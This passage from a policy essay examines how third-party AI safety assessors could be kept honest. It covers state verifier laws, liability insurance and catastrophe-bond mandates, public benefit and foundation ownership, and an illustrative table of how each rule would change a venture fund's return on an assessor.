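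Sources disagree about whether California's SB 813 became law. LawAI's essay describes a version that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards, and reports that the bill failed. Kalkar and colleagues list SB 813 as enacted in September 2026, and Johnson also reports that the governor signed a law on verifiers that month. The enacted version lets organizations earn an official designation by demonstrating their expertise, independence and methods, but doesn't require developers to use designated organizations.

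Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer, since a verified company can use the verification as evidence if somebody sues it. Porter's maker might find that worth paying for. The benefit is the same whether the verifier was strict or merely acceptable to the state, so the five licenses will be only as meaningful as the department's checks on their holders. Illinois comes closest to addressing payment by requiring auditors to be financially independent of developers, but the rule's effect depends largely on whether "financially independent" rules out a large audit fee.

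### Insurers as inspectors

LawAI's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance, since an insurer pays for its own misjudgments. It adds that insurers want to reduce risk because lower premiums attract customers and because every accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them money. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick. All three work for AIUC, which would profit from an insurance mandate.

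A catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests making catastrophe bonds a condition of a developer's license. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets while the developer paid them a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money. They would therefore want an honest estimate of the danger before buying, but once they held the bonds, they would prefer a low one.

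The history of insurance against cyberattacks is discouraging. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the market took about 20 years to mature and never built the means to verify what its customers were doing. Insurers relied heavily on questionnaires. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack, saying the customer had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication. CSIS finds that insurers also can't see which AI models their customers run, or whether the promised safeguards exist.

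The size of the policies probably explains part of this. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and cuts the yearly chance of a full claim from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. On a $1 billion policy, it cuts expected claims by $2 million a year. On a $2 million policy for Porter's maker, it cuts them by $4,000, so the insurer will send a form instead of an inspector. American nuclear insurers have few customers and face enormous claims, and they send engineers to inspect the plants. Frontier developers resemble reactor operators more than they resemble the thousands of small companies that buy cyber insurance.

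An insurance mandate could therefore work for frontier developers if it required very large policies and stopped developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. For companies like Porter's maker, insurers would probably rely on cheap certificates, and they would have little money at stake in any one company.

### Public benefit companies and foundations

Some assessors try to protect their judgment through their legal form. AIUC and Apollo Research, for example, are public benefit corporations. In *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021) examined the purposes stated in the charters of the largest such companies and found that most were too vague to enforce.

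In Delaware, where many American start-ups register, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. A hotel chain that relied on a careless certificate for Porter could not bring such a suit. Since 2020, shareholders have been able to drop public benefit status by a simple majority vote. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, found that mainstream venture firms were investing in these companies, which suggests that the legal form does not worry them much.

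Ownership by a foundation changes more, because the foundation has no investors waiting for a sale. That would remove the extra reason for leniency that a planned sale creates. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned Danish companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. But the study did not measure honesty, and a long-lived assessor still has a reason to keep its clients happy so that they return. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, also found that results depended on how much distance the foundation kept from the company's managers, so a foundation that leaves everything to them may add little.

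Legal control can also fail under pressure. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff. A foundation that controls an assessor might face the same pressure if the assessor's best examiners held shares and wanted to sell.

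### What the rules would do to an investor's return

Suppose a venture fund puts $10 million into an assessor like Porter's and holds 15 percent when the firm is sold. Without new rules, the firm has a 5 percent chance of selling for $4 billion, a 20 percent chance of selling for $400 million, and a 75 percent chance of failing. The average sale price, counting failures as zero, is $280 million, and the fund's share is $42 million. These chances and the effects of each rule below are invented, but they show where a rule would hurt the fund's return.

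| Rule | Assumed effect | Average value of the fund's stake |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | None | $42 million |
| Assessor becomes a public benefit corporation | None | $42 million |
| A law requires assessments, and clients choose the assessor | 8 percent chance of the large sale, 27 percent of the smaller one | $64 million |
| An inspector re-checks one report in five | Both sale prices fall by a tenth | $38 million |
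| The assessor may sell nothing else to companies it assesses | Both sale prices fall by a quarter | $32 million |
| Developers may not buy assessors | 3 percent chance of the large sale, 22 percent of the smaller one | $31 million |
| A law requires assessments, and a pool assigns assessors for a fixed fee | No large sale; 50 percent chance of the smaller one | $30 million |

The $200 million fund described earlier invests $160 million and wants $600 million back, so each $10 million has to return $37.5 million on average. On these figures, it would invest elsewhere under the last three rules. The pool does the most to stop clients from buying leniency, but it also rules out the very large sale that the fund depends on.

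A smaller fund might welcome the pool. The $20 million fund described earlier needs only a $200 million sale to get its money back, and the pool raises the chance of one from 25 to 50 percent. Established certifiers such as DNV, which don't need a sale, would also find steady fees attractive. So a pool would probably change who invests in assessors more than it would reduce the number of assessors.

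A ban on portfolio conflicts would work similarly. It would leave the assessor's business untouched but force a fund such as Andreessen Horowitz to choose between investing in the assessor and investing in the developer. A fund with a large stake in OpenAI would probably give up the assessor, leaving it with fewer bidders for its shares.

On these figures, venture investors in assessors would gain most from a law that requires assessments but lets clients choose the assessor, which is roughly what LawAI says the FRONTIER Act would do. Adding re-checks would lower the value of the fund's stake from $64 million to about $58 million, still well above the $37.5 million the fund needs.
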